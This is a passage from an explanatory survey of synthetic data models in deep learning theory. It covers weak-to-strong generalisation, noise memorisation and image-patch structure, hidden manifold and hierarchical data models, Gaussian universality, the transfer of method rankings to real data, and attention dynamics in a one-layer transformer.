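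| 20,000 | 135 | Nearly perfect early in training, then falls |

With 75 examples, the student fitted all of its teacher's labels but gained almost nothing on new examples, which is harmful overfitting. With 2,000 examples, it surpassed its teacher. These results follow the predicted pattern, but the simulation does not meet all the conditions of the theorems, which require far more coordinates than examples and many more overlapping examples than hard-only ones.

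### Why longer training can undo the gain

A separate theorem shows that a student with abundant data reaches a point early in training at which it predicts the true label of every training example, including those the teacher got wrong. It then agrees with the teacher's labels only about as often as the teacher is correct, because it disagrees with every wrong label. With 20,000 examples, further training raised this agreement and lowered accuracy on new examples.

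The paper's informal explanation is that wrongly labelled examples eventually dominate the gradient. Suppose the hard signal adds 1 to the margin of a correctly labelled hard-only example and subtracts 1 from the margin of a wrongly labelled one. The logistic loss then gives the correctly labelled example a weight of 0.27 and the wrongly labelled one a weight of 0.73. The two kinds are equally common, so their combined gradient pushes the student to unlearn the hard signal. The overlapping examples push the other way, but only weakly once the easy signal has given them large margins. When data are scarce, memorised noise evens out the margins, as in the model of Kou and colleagues, so the wrongly labelled examples do not gain this extra weight.

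The decline could also come from the student imitating its teacher. The teacher's guesses on hard-only examples depend on the noise according to fixed weights, which the student may be able to learn from 20,000 examples. Comparing the two models on new hard-only examples would help distinguish the explanations. They should agree about half the time if the student has only forgotten the hard signal, and more often if it is imitating the teacher.

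Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general limit on what a student gains by copying its teacher. The student's average loss can be lower than the teacher's by at most a constant times √D, where D measures how far the two models' predicted probabilities differ. If D is zero, the two losses are equal. The student must therefore disagree with its teacher to improve on it, but disagreement can also make it worse. The bound is compatible with benign overfitting because D is measured over the whole data distribution, so a student can match its teacher on the training examples and still disagree on new ones. In the simulation, a perfect student would have to disagree with its teacher on about 15% of new examples.

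*From Linear to Nonlinear* also uses altered MNIST images to test the effect of the amount of data. Each image joins two digits that are both even or both odd, and the task is to say which. The digits 4 to 9 are dimmed to 2% of their brightness to make them hard, and random noise surrounds each digit. The teacher is a small fully connected network and the student is a convolutional one. The table gives mean accuracies over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

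| Student's training examples | Teacher | Student | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 86.1% (0.5) | 84.6% (4.0) | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% (0.1) | 88.3% (1.3) | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% (1.5) | 88.5% (2.9) | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% (0.5) | 87.4% (2.7) | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% (1.4) | 86.6% (1.2) | +0.7 |

The gain rises and then shrinks, as in the simulation. But most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so five runs are too few to establish the pattern.

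### Eliciting a feature from pre-training

The students in these models had learned nothing useful before training on the teacher's labels. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student that pre-training has partly prepared for the task. In their model, an input is a vector of d numbers that represents a prompt and a response. The correct reward is a sum of terms, one for each of several tasks, and each term depends on one direction in the input. During pre-training, the student has learned a smaller subspace of s dimensions that contains the direction, but not the direction itself.

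The teacher is a small network that specialises in one task, and its hidden units already point almost exactly in the right direction. Training repeats four steps:

1. The student generates an input, nearly always within the task's subspace.
2. The teacher scores it.
3. The training algorithm limits the score z to a small range and replaces it with z·exp(z).
4. The student's hidden units take a gradient step based on the new score.

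The subspace gives the student a head start. With 1,024 input dimensions and a subspace of 128, a random direction within the subspace has a typical alignment of 0.09 with the correct one, compared with 0.03 for a random direction in the full space. (Alignment is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so 1 is perfect.)

The altered score also speeds up learning. The simulation used a fourth-degree polynomial reward. With plain scores, a small alignment a grows at a rate proportional to a³. With the altered score, the rate is proportional to a, which is more than 100 times as fast at an alignment of 0.09. The number of steps in the main theorem therefore grows as s^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the full dimension d.

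In the simulation, hidden units for the target task that started with enough alignment reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps. Units for a related task kept almost all of their alignment with their own direction. Awano and Suzuki compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on direct labels for inputs drawn from the full space. After 20 million steps, the units for the target task had still not converged, but fine-tuning had already damaged the related task's feature by turning its units towards the target direction, to an alignment of about 0.8.

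The two methods differ in their inputs and in how they transform the score, as well as in their labels, so this comparison does not show that a weak teacher's labels are better than correct ones. Correct labels on the student's own inputs, with the same transformation, would presumably elicit the feature at least as well.

In this account, the teacher knows the target feature but lacks features for other tasks that the student has. The student surpasses the teacher by learning the target feature while keeping those other features. The theorem does not guarantee that the student will represent the target feature more accurately than the teacher does, so this result differs from the higher accuracy on a single task that Burns and colleagues measured.

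### How to tell a new feature from an old one

Researchers could freeze the student before it sees any of the teacher's labels, then train a linear classifier on its hidden representation, using correct labels for hard-only examples. If the classifier does well on new examples, the student already represented the hard pattern. If the classifier does well only after the student has trained on the teacher's labels, that training created or greatly improved the feature. Researchers would also need to test an untrained network for comparison, because a linear classifier can sometimes read a feature from random hidden units, as Hermann and Lampinen found for colour and shape.

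In their language-model experiments, Shin and colleagues left the internal representation of the student, Llama 3 8B, unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, so any gain over the teacher must have come from features that the student already had. This suggests that overlapping examples can help to select existing features as well as create new ones, so the overlap account is compatible with elicitation.

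A controlled experiment could vary both the student's pre-training and the overlap in its later training data. All the students would learn from the same teacher and be tested on hard-only examples. The expected results would be as follows.

| Pre-training data | With overlapping examples | Without overlapping examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hard pattern | Above chance if there are enough examples | Chance |
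| Hard and easy patterns together | Above chance, probably with fewer examples | Possibly above chance |

If the student succeeded without overlapping examples, that would be the clearest sign of elicitation, because the teacher's labels would contain no useful information about the hard pattern. The student must then have linked it to the easy one during pre-training. If the student succeeded with overlapping examples but no relevant pre-training, that would show it had learned a new feature. This experiment would be difficult with existing language models, because their pre-training text already contains much human-level work on the test tasks. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make abilities easier to elicit than in a system whose knowledge went beyond anything people had written.

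Each model also leaves out something that could change the answer. The Gaussian mixture has no pattern that is hard for the student. The linear-teacher proof omits pre-training, and its teacher makes errors unrelated to the true label. If a teacher instead gave the wrong label to every hard-only example, the 60 hard patches in those examples would outweigh the 30 in the overlapping ones, and the student would learn to associate the hard signal with the wrong label. The elicitation proof covers only the student's hidden units, so it does not show that the student's final scores improve or remain accurate on other tasks.

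The student has no ready-made feature for its teacher's labels in any of the three models. A capable system trained on human text may well have such a feature for human judgements, including predictable mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore expect imitation to be a greater danger with human supervisors than in their own experiments. In the linear-teacher simulation, a feature for the teacher's labels would match every training label, while the true labels matched only about 85% of them.

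## How far do these models capture real data?

The models of weak-to-strong learning leave out much of what happens in a large language model, and every other synthetic data model leaves something out too. Photographs are not sums of perpendicular vectors and Gaussian noise. How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants from the model. There are three separate tests:

- **Structure:** do real data have the properties that the model assumes?
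- **Learning curves:** does the model predict how the error on real data falls as the training set grows?
- **Rankings:** if one training method beats another on synthetic data, does it also win on real tasks?

A synthetic data model can match real data on one measure but not on another. Gaussian inputs, for example, look nothing like handwritten digits, but a model that uses them can predict the error of some digit classifiers very closely.

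### What small patches of photographs look like

The results on memorisation in the two-patch model depend on noise vectors that are nearly at right angles to one another. In *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) analysed ten million patches of 3 by 3 pixels from CIFAR-10, each containing 27 numbers. Three directions account for 90% of the variance among these patches. Whole images contain 3,072 numbers and need more than 100 directions to reach the same share.

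We can compare this with the two-patch model by calculating how much two random patches overlap after subtracting the average patch from both. If three directions hold 90% of the variance, the typical inner product of two patches is at least 0.9/√3, or 52%, of their average squared length, compared with 1% for noise spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates. Real patches of this size are therefore far from perpendicular, and a filter that responds to one will usually respond to many others.

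How patches are arranged affects memorisation. Gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the largest second derivative of the loss is at most about 2/η. Liang and colleagues prove that, in a two-layer convolutional network, this condition limits the size of the weights, strictly for filters that respond to many patches and very loosely for filters that respond to only one. If every training example contains a patch of length 1 that appears nowhere else, and no patch is longer, a network with at most one filter per example can fit any labels and still meet the condition. The two-patch data come close to this case, because every example has its own noise patch. CIFAR-10 does not, because most of its patches lie deep among the others, where no hyperplane can separate one from the rest.

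When trained on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, a convolutional network's training loss levelled off near the noise level, while a fully connected network of the same width fitted the noise. A convolutional network given random patches spread over a sphere quickly fitted the noisy labels as well.

The assumption of nearly perpendicular noise is therefore wrong for small filters that read raw pixels. It may be more accurate deeper in a network, where filters can read many more numbers. A 3-by-3 filter in a later layer of a ResNet-50 can read up to 4,608 (512 channels at each of nine positions). Liang and colleagues leave such layers to future work. Deep networks do memorise, as Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNets did on CIFAR-100.

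Whether the data have the assumed structure also depends on the network. Liang and colleagues give the example of a point on a sphere, described by three numbers with two zeros inserted after each. A filter applied to coordinates 1, 2 and 3 receives one number and two zeros, so its patches lie along a line. A filter applied to coordinates 1, 4 and 7 receives all three numbers, so its patches cover the sphere. Only a network with the second filter can easily isolate single patches.

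There is less evidence on whether real features are perpendicular, because photographs don't come with a list of their feature vectors. The multi-view model requires two perpendicular vectors per class, or 200 for CIFAR-100, but a patch of 27 numbers allows at most 27. If such features exist, they must be in larger regions or deeper layers. Allen-Zhu and Li's channel-splitting experiment suggests that deeper layers contain several partly separate sources of evidence, but it doesn't suggest that these sources are perpendicular.

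### Inputs generated from a few hidden variables

Some researchers have built more of the structure of real data into the recipe. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, start from estimates that MNIST digits vary in only about 14 independent ways and CIFAR-10 images in about 35. (This is compatible with the figure of more than 100 directions, because a curved surface can have few dimensions of its own and still bend through many directions.) Their hidden manifold model generates data as follows:

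1. Fix D feature vectors with N coordinates each.
2. For each example, draw D independent normal numbers, the hidden variables.
3. Multiply each feature vector by its hidden variable, add the results and divide by √D.
4. Apply a fixed nonlinear function f, such as the sign, to every coordinate. This gives the input.
5. Compute the label by feeding the hidden variables, not the input, into a fixed two-layer network.

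The inputs are not normally distributed and their coordinates are correlated, which would usually make the model hard to analyse. But each hidden unit of the trained network takes a weighted sum of many coordinates. Goldt and colleagues show that these sums are jointly normal when N and D are both large and the weights do not line up too closely with the feature vectors. They call this the Gaussian equivalence property.

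The function f then matters only through the averages of f(u), u·f(u) and f(u)², where u is a standard normal variable. For the sign function, these are 0, 0.80 and 1. Each input coordinate therefore acts like 0.80 times the sum from step 3 plus independent noise, even though the recipe contains no noise. The variance of this noise is 1 − 0.80² = 0.36, about a third of the input's variance.

The main prediction is that the final test error rises with D/N, the number of hidden variables relative to the input size. In simulations with 25 to 200 hidden variables, the errors came closer to the predicted values as D grew. The learning rate barely affected the final error.

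In one of two comparisons between the hidden manifold model and real images, Goldt and colleagues trained networks of different widths. The error of every network first fell to that of a network with a single hidden unit and stayed there for a while, and then the wider networks improved further. This happened on the synthetic data and on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, the hidden units go through the same kind of transition in an older model with plain Gaussian inputs, so the result does not favour the hidden manifold model in particular.

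The other comparison does distinguish between the two models. The researchers repeated an earlier experiment, training 100 networks for one pass each through the training set and counting how often each example was classified correctly.

| Inputs | Labels | Are some examples consistently easy or hard? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 images | True | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 images | Shuffled | No |
| Gaussian | Computed from the input | No |
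| Hidden manifold | Computed from the input | Yes |
| Hidden manifold | Computed from the hidden variables | Yes |

The hidden manifold inputs reproduce a property of CIFAR-10 that Gaussian inputs lack. The last two rows show that this property comes from the inputs, since the result here is the same whether or not the labels depend on the hidden variables.

The theory assumes that the network sees each example only once, so it cannot describe how the network memorises training examples. The formulas are also most accurate when D is large, but the estimate of D for MNIST is only 14.

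### Features made of smaller features

The hidden manifold model has a single layer of features, but photographs have several. A face consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, and each of these consists of edges. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) imitate this with the random hierarchy model, which works like a grammar. Each class can produce any of m groups of s high-level features. Each of those features can produce any of m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels, the lowest of which is the input. The designer chooses the groups at random once, before generating any data, and no group can stand for two features. Groups that stand for the same feature are called synonyms.

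Suppose there are eight classes and three levels, with eight possible features at each level, eight synonyms per feature, and features in groups of two. Each input then has 2³ = 8 symbols, and there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

The main prediction is that a deep network needs about

(number of classes) × m^L

training examples. In this case that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs.

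The formula comes from counting how often symbols appear with each label. Within each class, synonyms occur equally often, so a network can recognise them by these counts. In the example, among inputs with a particular pair of symbols at a particular position, the share belonging to a given class typically differs from the average share by about 35%. With 4,096 training examples, about eight belong to that class and contain the pair at that position, so the random error in the estimated share is 1/√8, also about 35%. Random error hides the differences between groups of synonyms when there are many fewer examples. With many more, the network can treat synonyms alike, which replaces each pair with one symbol and shortens the problem.

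Cagnetta and colleagues proved this for one gradient step of a two-layer network that sees a single patch, and tested the full prediction by experiment. Convolutional networks with one layer more than the hierarchy followed the formula closely, and their internal representations stopped distinguishing synonyms at about the same number of examples. Two-layer networks and deep networks trained in a way that keeps their features almost unchanged did much worse, needing a fixed share of all possible inputs.

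In another version of the task, every low-level group was equally common in every class. This removes the clue that the counting argument relies on, although the input still determines the label. The simplest case is parity, which extends the XOR rule to more inputs. Deep networks stayed close to chance on this version, particularly with more than two symbols, even after training on over 90% of all possible inputs. A hierarchical task is therefore learnable only if its low-level features are individually correlated with the label.

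For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms. The formula then gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This is a weak test because they chose these values rather than measuring them. With four levels, the same range of synonyms would give about 6,000 to 500,000 examples.

The model contains no noise or spurious features, but it suggests how a network could learn a shortcut instead of the core feature in hierarchical data. If a designer added one symbol that agreed with the class 90% of the time, a few dozen examples would probably be enough to reveal it, compared with thousands for the core feature.

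### When Gaussian data predict real learning curves

A learning curve shows how the error changes with the number of training examples. The theorems about the two-patch model do not predict this curve for any real dataset, because they contain unspecified constants and require a known signal vector. Gaussian models can predict it because they ignore the individual features. Researchers measure the mean of each input coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates in the real data, then analyse normally distributed inputs with the same means and covariances.

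*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) analyses a setting in which one set of normally distributed variables determines the label and the trained model receives a correlated set as input. This model is linear in its inputs, like the last layer of a network. The paper proves formulas for the model's training and test error when the numbers of examples and variables are both large.

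For a test example, the formulas depend on only three numbers: the variance ρ of the correct output, the variance q of the model's output, and the covariance m of the two. (These letters are unrelated to the ones above.) The average squared error is ρ + q − 2m. If the model instead predicts a class from the sign of its output, it is wrong with probability arccos(m/√(ρq))/π. For example, with ρ = 1 and q = m = 0.8, the average squared error is 0.2 and the classification error is about 15%.

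Loureiro and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, using ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights, to tell odd digits from even ones. The predicted curve of error against training set size matched the measured one for raw pixels, random nonlinear features and two other standard transformations. It also matched when the inputs came from an image generator and the features from a trained network. They estimated the covariances from the full dataset, so the theory predicts how the error depends on the size of the training set, but not what the data look like.

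For any fixed linear model, the Gaussian copy gives the same average squared error as the real data, because that error depends only on averages and covariances, which the copy reproduces. The copy may not match the share of wrong predictions, which depends on the whole distribution of the model's output.

A Gaussian approximation can greatly underestimate the error of a classifier that relies on a shortcut. Suppose the classifier uses a spurious feature that agrees with the label 99% of the time, so its margin is 1 on majority examples and −1 on minority examples. The margin has a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.20. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would be negative less than once in a million examples, but the classifier is wrong on one in a hundred. The approximation almost eliminates the minority group, which is where the shortcut fails.

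Gaussian models sometimes fail on real data. Loureiro and colleagues report cases where their curves differ from the real ones. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) compared the raw pixels of MNIST with a Gaussian copy that had the same averages and covariances. The trained model's outputs on the real digits were clearly not normally distributed, and its performance differed substantially between the two datasets. A theory that allowed for non-Gaussian data matched the real outputs closely.

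The relation between the labels and the clusters also matters. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) describes an earlier proof that a single Gaussian can replace a mixture of Gaussians with equal covariances, provided the rule that generates the labels is uncorrelated with the cluster centres. In most classification tasks, and in the two-patch model, the label determines the centre, so the proof does not apply.

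Gaussian models do better when the labels are random. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (2022) reports small departures from the single-Gaussian prediction for very uneven mixtures, but not in experiments on real datasets. Fitting random labels is pure memorisation, so Gaussian models may be better at describing how easily a linear classifier memorises real inputs than at describing which features it learns.

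### Do rankings of methods carry over?

A synthetic model can guide the choice of training method if it ranks the methods correctly, even if its learning curves are inaccurate. Part-synthetic datasets are a useful intermediate step between synthetic and real data. Waterbirds, for example, consists of photographed birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The designer chooses how often the bird and background match, as in a fully synthetic dataset, but the images show real feathers, trees and waves.

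Some results from synthetic data carry over to Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models could do worse on the smallest groups in Waterbirds, in their synthetic vectors and in the unaltered portraits of CelebA. But Waterbirds still has one main shortcut, with known groups and a correlation that the designer set. A method that needs this information may look better on Waterbirds than it would on photographs that nobody has sorted into groups.

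Wiles and colleagues made a much broader comparison in 2021, training more than 85,000 models with 19 methods, including IRM, JTT, several kinds of augmentation and ImageNet pretraining. Four of their six datasets showed simple shapes or objects under controlled conditions. The other two were Camelyon17, which contains cell images from several hospitals, and iWildCam. For each dataset, they chose one attribute as the label and another to shift, then created a spurious correlation, low-data drift and an unseen data shift. They also varied the number of wrong labels and the training set size. In the test sets, all combinations of the two attributes were meant to be equally common.

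| Shift | Methods that did best overall |
| --- | --- |
| Spurious correlation | Learned augmentation with CycleGAN |
| Low-data drift | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| Unseen data shift | Pretraining on ImageNet and standard ImageNet augmentation |

CycleGAN is an image generator that learns to change the attribute whose distribution shifts, such as an object's colour, while keeping the rest of the image the same. The altered images provide the counterexamples missing from the training set.

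The rankings of methods on the controlled datasets did not carry over reliably to real data. Under the unseen data shift, pretraining was best on the controlled datasets. On Camelyon17, the best methods were augmentation and DANN, a method designed to remove information about the shifting attribute from the representation. On iWildCam, a vision transformer and a simple fully connected network did best. Methods designed for distribution shift, such as IRM, were rarely much better than ordinary augmentation.

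Results differed within the artificial data as well as between artificial and real data. Randomly changing colours was essential on two of the controlled datasets but harmful on Camelyon17, probably because the colour of a stained cell carries information. On one of the controlled datasets, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not to unseen colours when the task was to name the shape. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks extract colour more easily than shape. Swapping the attribute to be predicted with the one that shifts can therefore matter more than the choice of method.

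The reasons for success were more consistent than the rankings. Augmentation helped when it changed an attribute that should not affect the label. Otherwise it did harm or wasted capacity. The synthetic models of augmentation predict this pattern but cannot predict which attributes are irrelevant in images of cells.

The comparison is now five years old, its pretraining used only ImageNet, and it predates the Muon optimiser. Ruan and colleagues tested Muon on corrupted images and text in 2026, but they compared optimisers, not the methods designed for spurious correlations, so their results do not update the earlier ranking.

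### Do the results reach transformers?

Most theorems about feature learning concern two-layer networks without attention, the operation a transformer uses to calculate how much weight to give each part of its input. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the synthetic-data approach to a transformer with one attention layer.

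The network has to learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Each input is one of K orthonormal feature vectors, and the correct answer is that vector's inner product with a hidden vector, which is different for every prompt. The prompt ends with a query whose feature has already appeared among the examples, so the network can answer it by giving all its attention to those earlier copies and copying their answer.

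Training raises the attention score between matching features and lowers the score between different ones. At test time, the researchers replace all K features with a new perpendicular set. They prove that the score between a new feature u′ and a query feature u is then

C · (⟨Pu′, Pu⟩ − ⟨u′, v̄⟩⟨u, v̄⟩).

Here P projects a vector onto the space spanned by the training features, v̄ is the vector of length 1 in the direction of their average, and C is a constant that grows as the training error falls. The softmax function turns the scores into shares of attention. With four features and a training error of 0.01, the values used in the researchers' simulation, the formula gives these results:

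| Test features | Attention on the right feature |
| --- | --- |
| Same as in training | 88% |
| Each turned 45 degrees into a new direction of its own | 61% |
| All perpendicular to the training features | 25% |
| In the same space, but the query is the average direction v̄ | 25% |

At 25% attention, the network weights all four features equally, which is no better than guessing. The last row shows that the network can fail completely even when the new features lie in the familiar space. The average direction is equally similar to every training feature, so it did not help the network tell them apart, and training gave it no weight.

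Deng and colleagues also study what happens if the network then trains on the new features. They assume that each new feature overlaps with only one old one. If two of these overlaps have the same sign, further training also reduces confusion between the two old features, and performance on the original data can improve. If the signs are opposite, confusion between the old features increases. In a simulation where one of two features was unchanged and the other was almost reversed, the network became worse on its original data.

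They looked for similar patterns in BERT, a language model with many layers. They trained it on fiction to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on other kinds of text, sorted by how far BERT's internal representations of the text were from those of the fiction. The error rose with distance for government documents, telephone conversations and articles from the magazine *Slate*, but fluctuated for travel writing. On a more distant dataset, the error fell, rose and fell again. The synthetic simulation also gave a rising error curve for small rotations and a more complicated one for large rotations.

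This is only loose support for the theory. The comparison covers the shapes of the curves rather than how closely predicted errors match measured ones, and a theory that allows both rising and falling curves is hard to contradict. BERT was also doing ordinary classification, not learning from examples in a prompt. In a more controlled test, the researchers rotated a third of the dimensions in BERT's internal representation. The error followed different patterns depending on whether the final classifier relied heavily on those dimensions, and both patterns had appeared in simulations with a small multi-layer transformer.

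The theory shows that researchers can analyse a simple transformer with the same kind of perpendicular features as a two-layer network, but not that the earlier results carry over. The model has no spurious feature, so it cannot test simplicity bias, and its main version has no noise, so that version cannot test noise memorisation. Another reason for caution is that the small transformer studied by Dragutinović and colleagues stopped generalising under SGD when they added components that ordinary transformers have.

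### The case for unrealistic models

Defenders of synthetic data models reply that a model can isolate a mechanism without resembling real data in every respect. Cagnetta and colleagues call this the physicist's approach, in which the model takes inspiration from the structure of natural problems but stays simple enough to study systematically. Liang and colleagues similarly combine a minimal network with idealised data to study the effect of small filters in isolation.

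An unrealistic model can be good evidence for a claim about a cause, because researchers can change one property of the data while preserving others. Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations between low-level features and classes while leaving the hierarchy intact, and the networks stopped learning. Nobody could make such a clean change to CIFAR-10. An unrealistic model can also refute a general claim. For example, if networks ignore a perfectly reliable feature in even one simple dataset, perfect reliability does not guarantee that a network will learn a feature.

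The argument still requires the synthetic data to be realistic, but only in the parts that the mechanism uses. For noise memorisation, each example must contain something that a filter can separate from the other examples, but this need not be Gaussian noise. The measurements of CIFAR-10 patches test the separability requirement directly, and small patches of raw pixels do not meet it.

The argument is weaker for claims about the size of an effect, such as the harm from feature contamination, because several mechanisms can operate at once in a real network. Details that seem unimportant can also change the result, as rotating the inputs of the three-part dataset did for Adam.

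Researchers can check for such surprises by adding realistic details to a synthetic model one at a time. For example, they could give the noise in the two-patch model the same covariance as real image patches and measure how many examples the network needs to learn the signal. If the signal stays perpendicular to the noise, the network should need fewer examples than with evenly spread noise of the same length, because overlapping noise vectors are harder to memorise separately. If the signal lies along one of the three main directions of the patches, the noise could hide it, and the network might need more examples.
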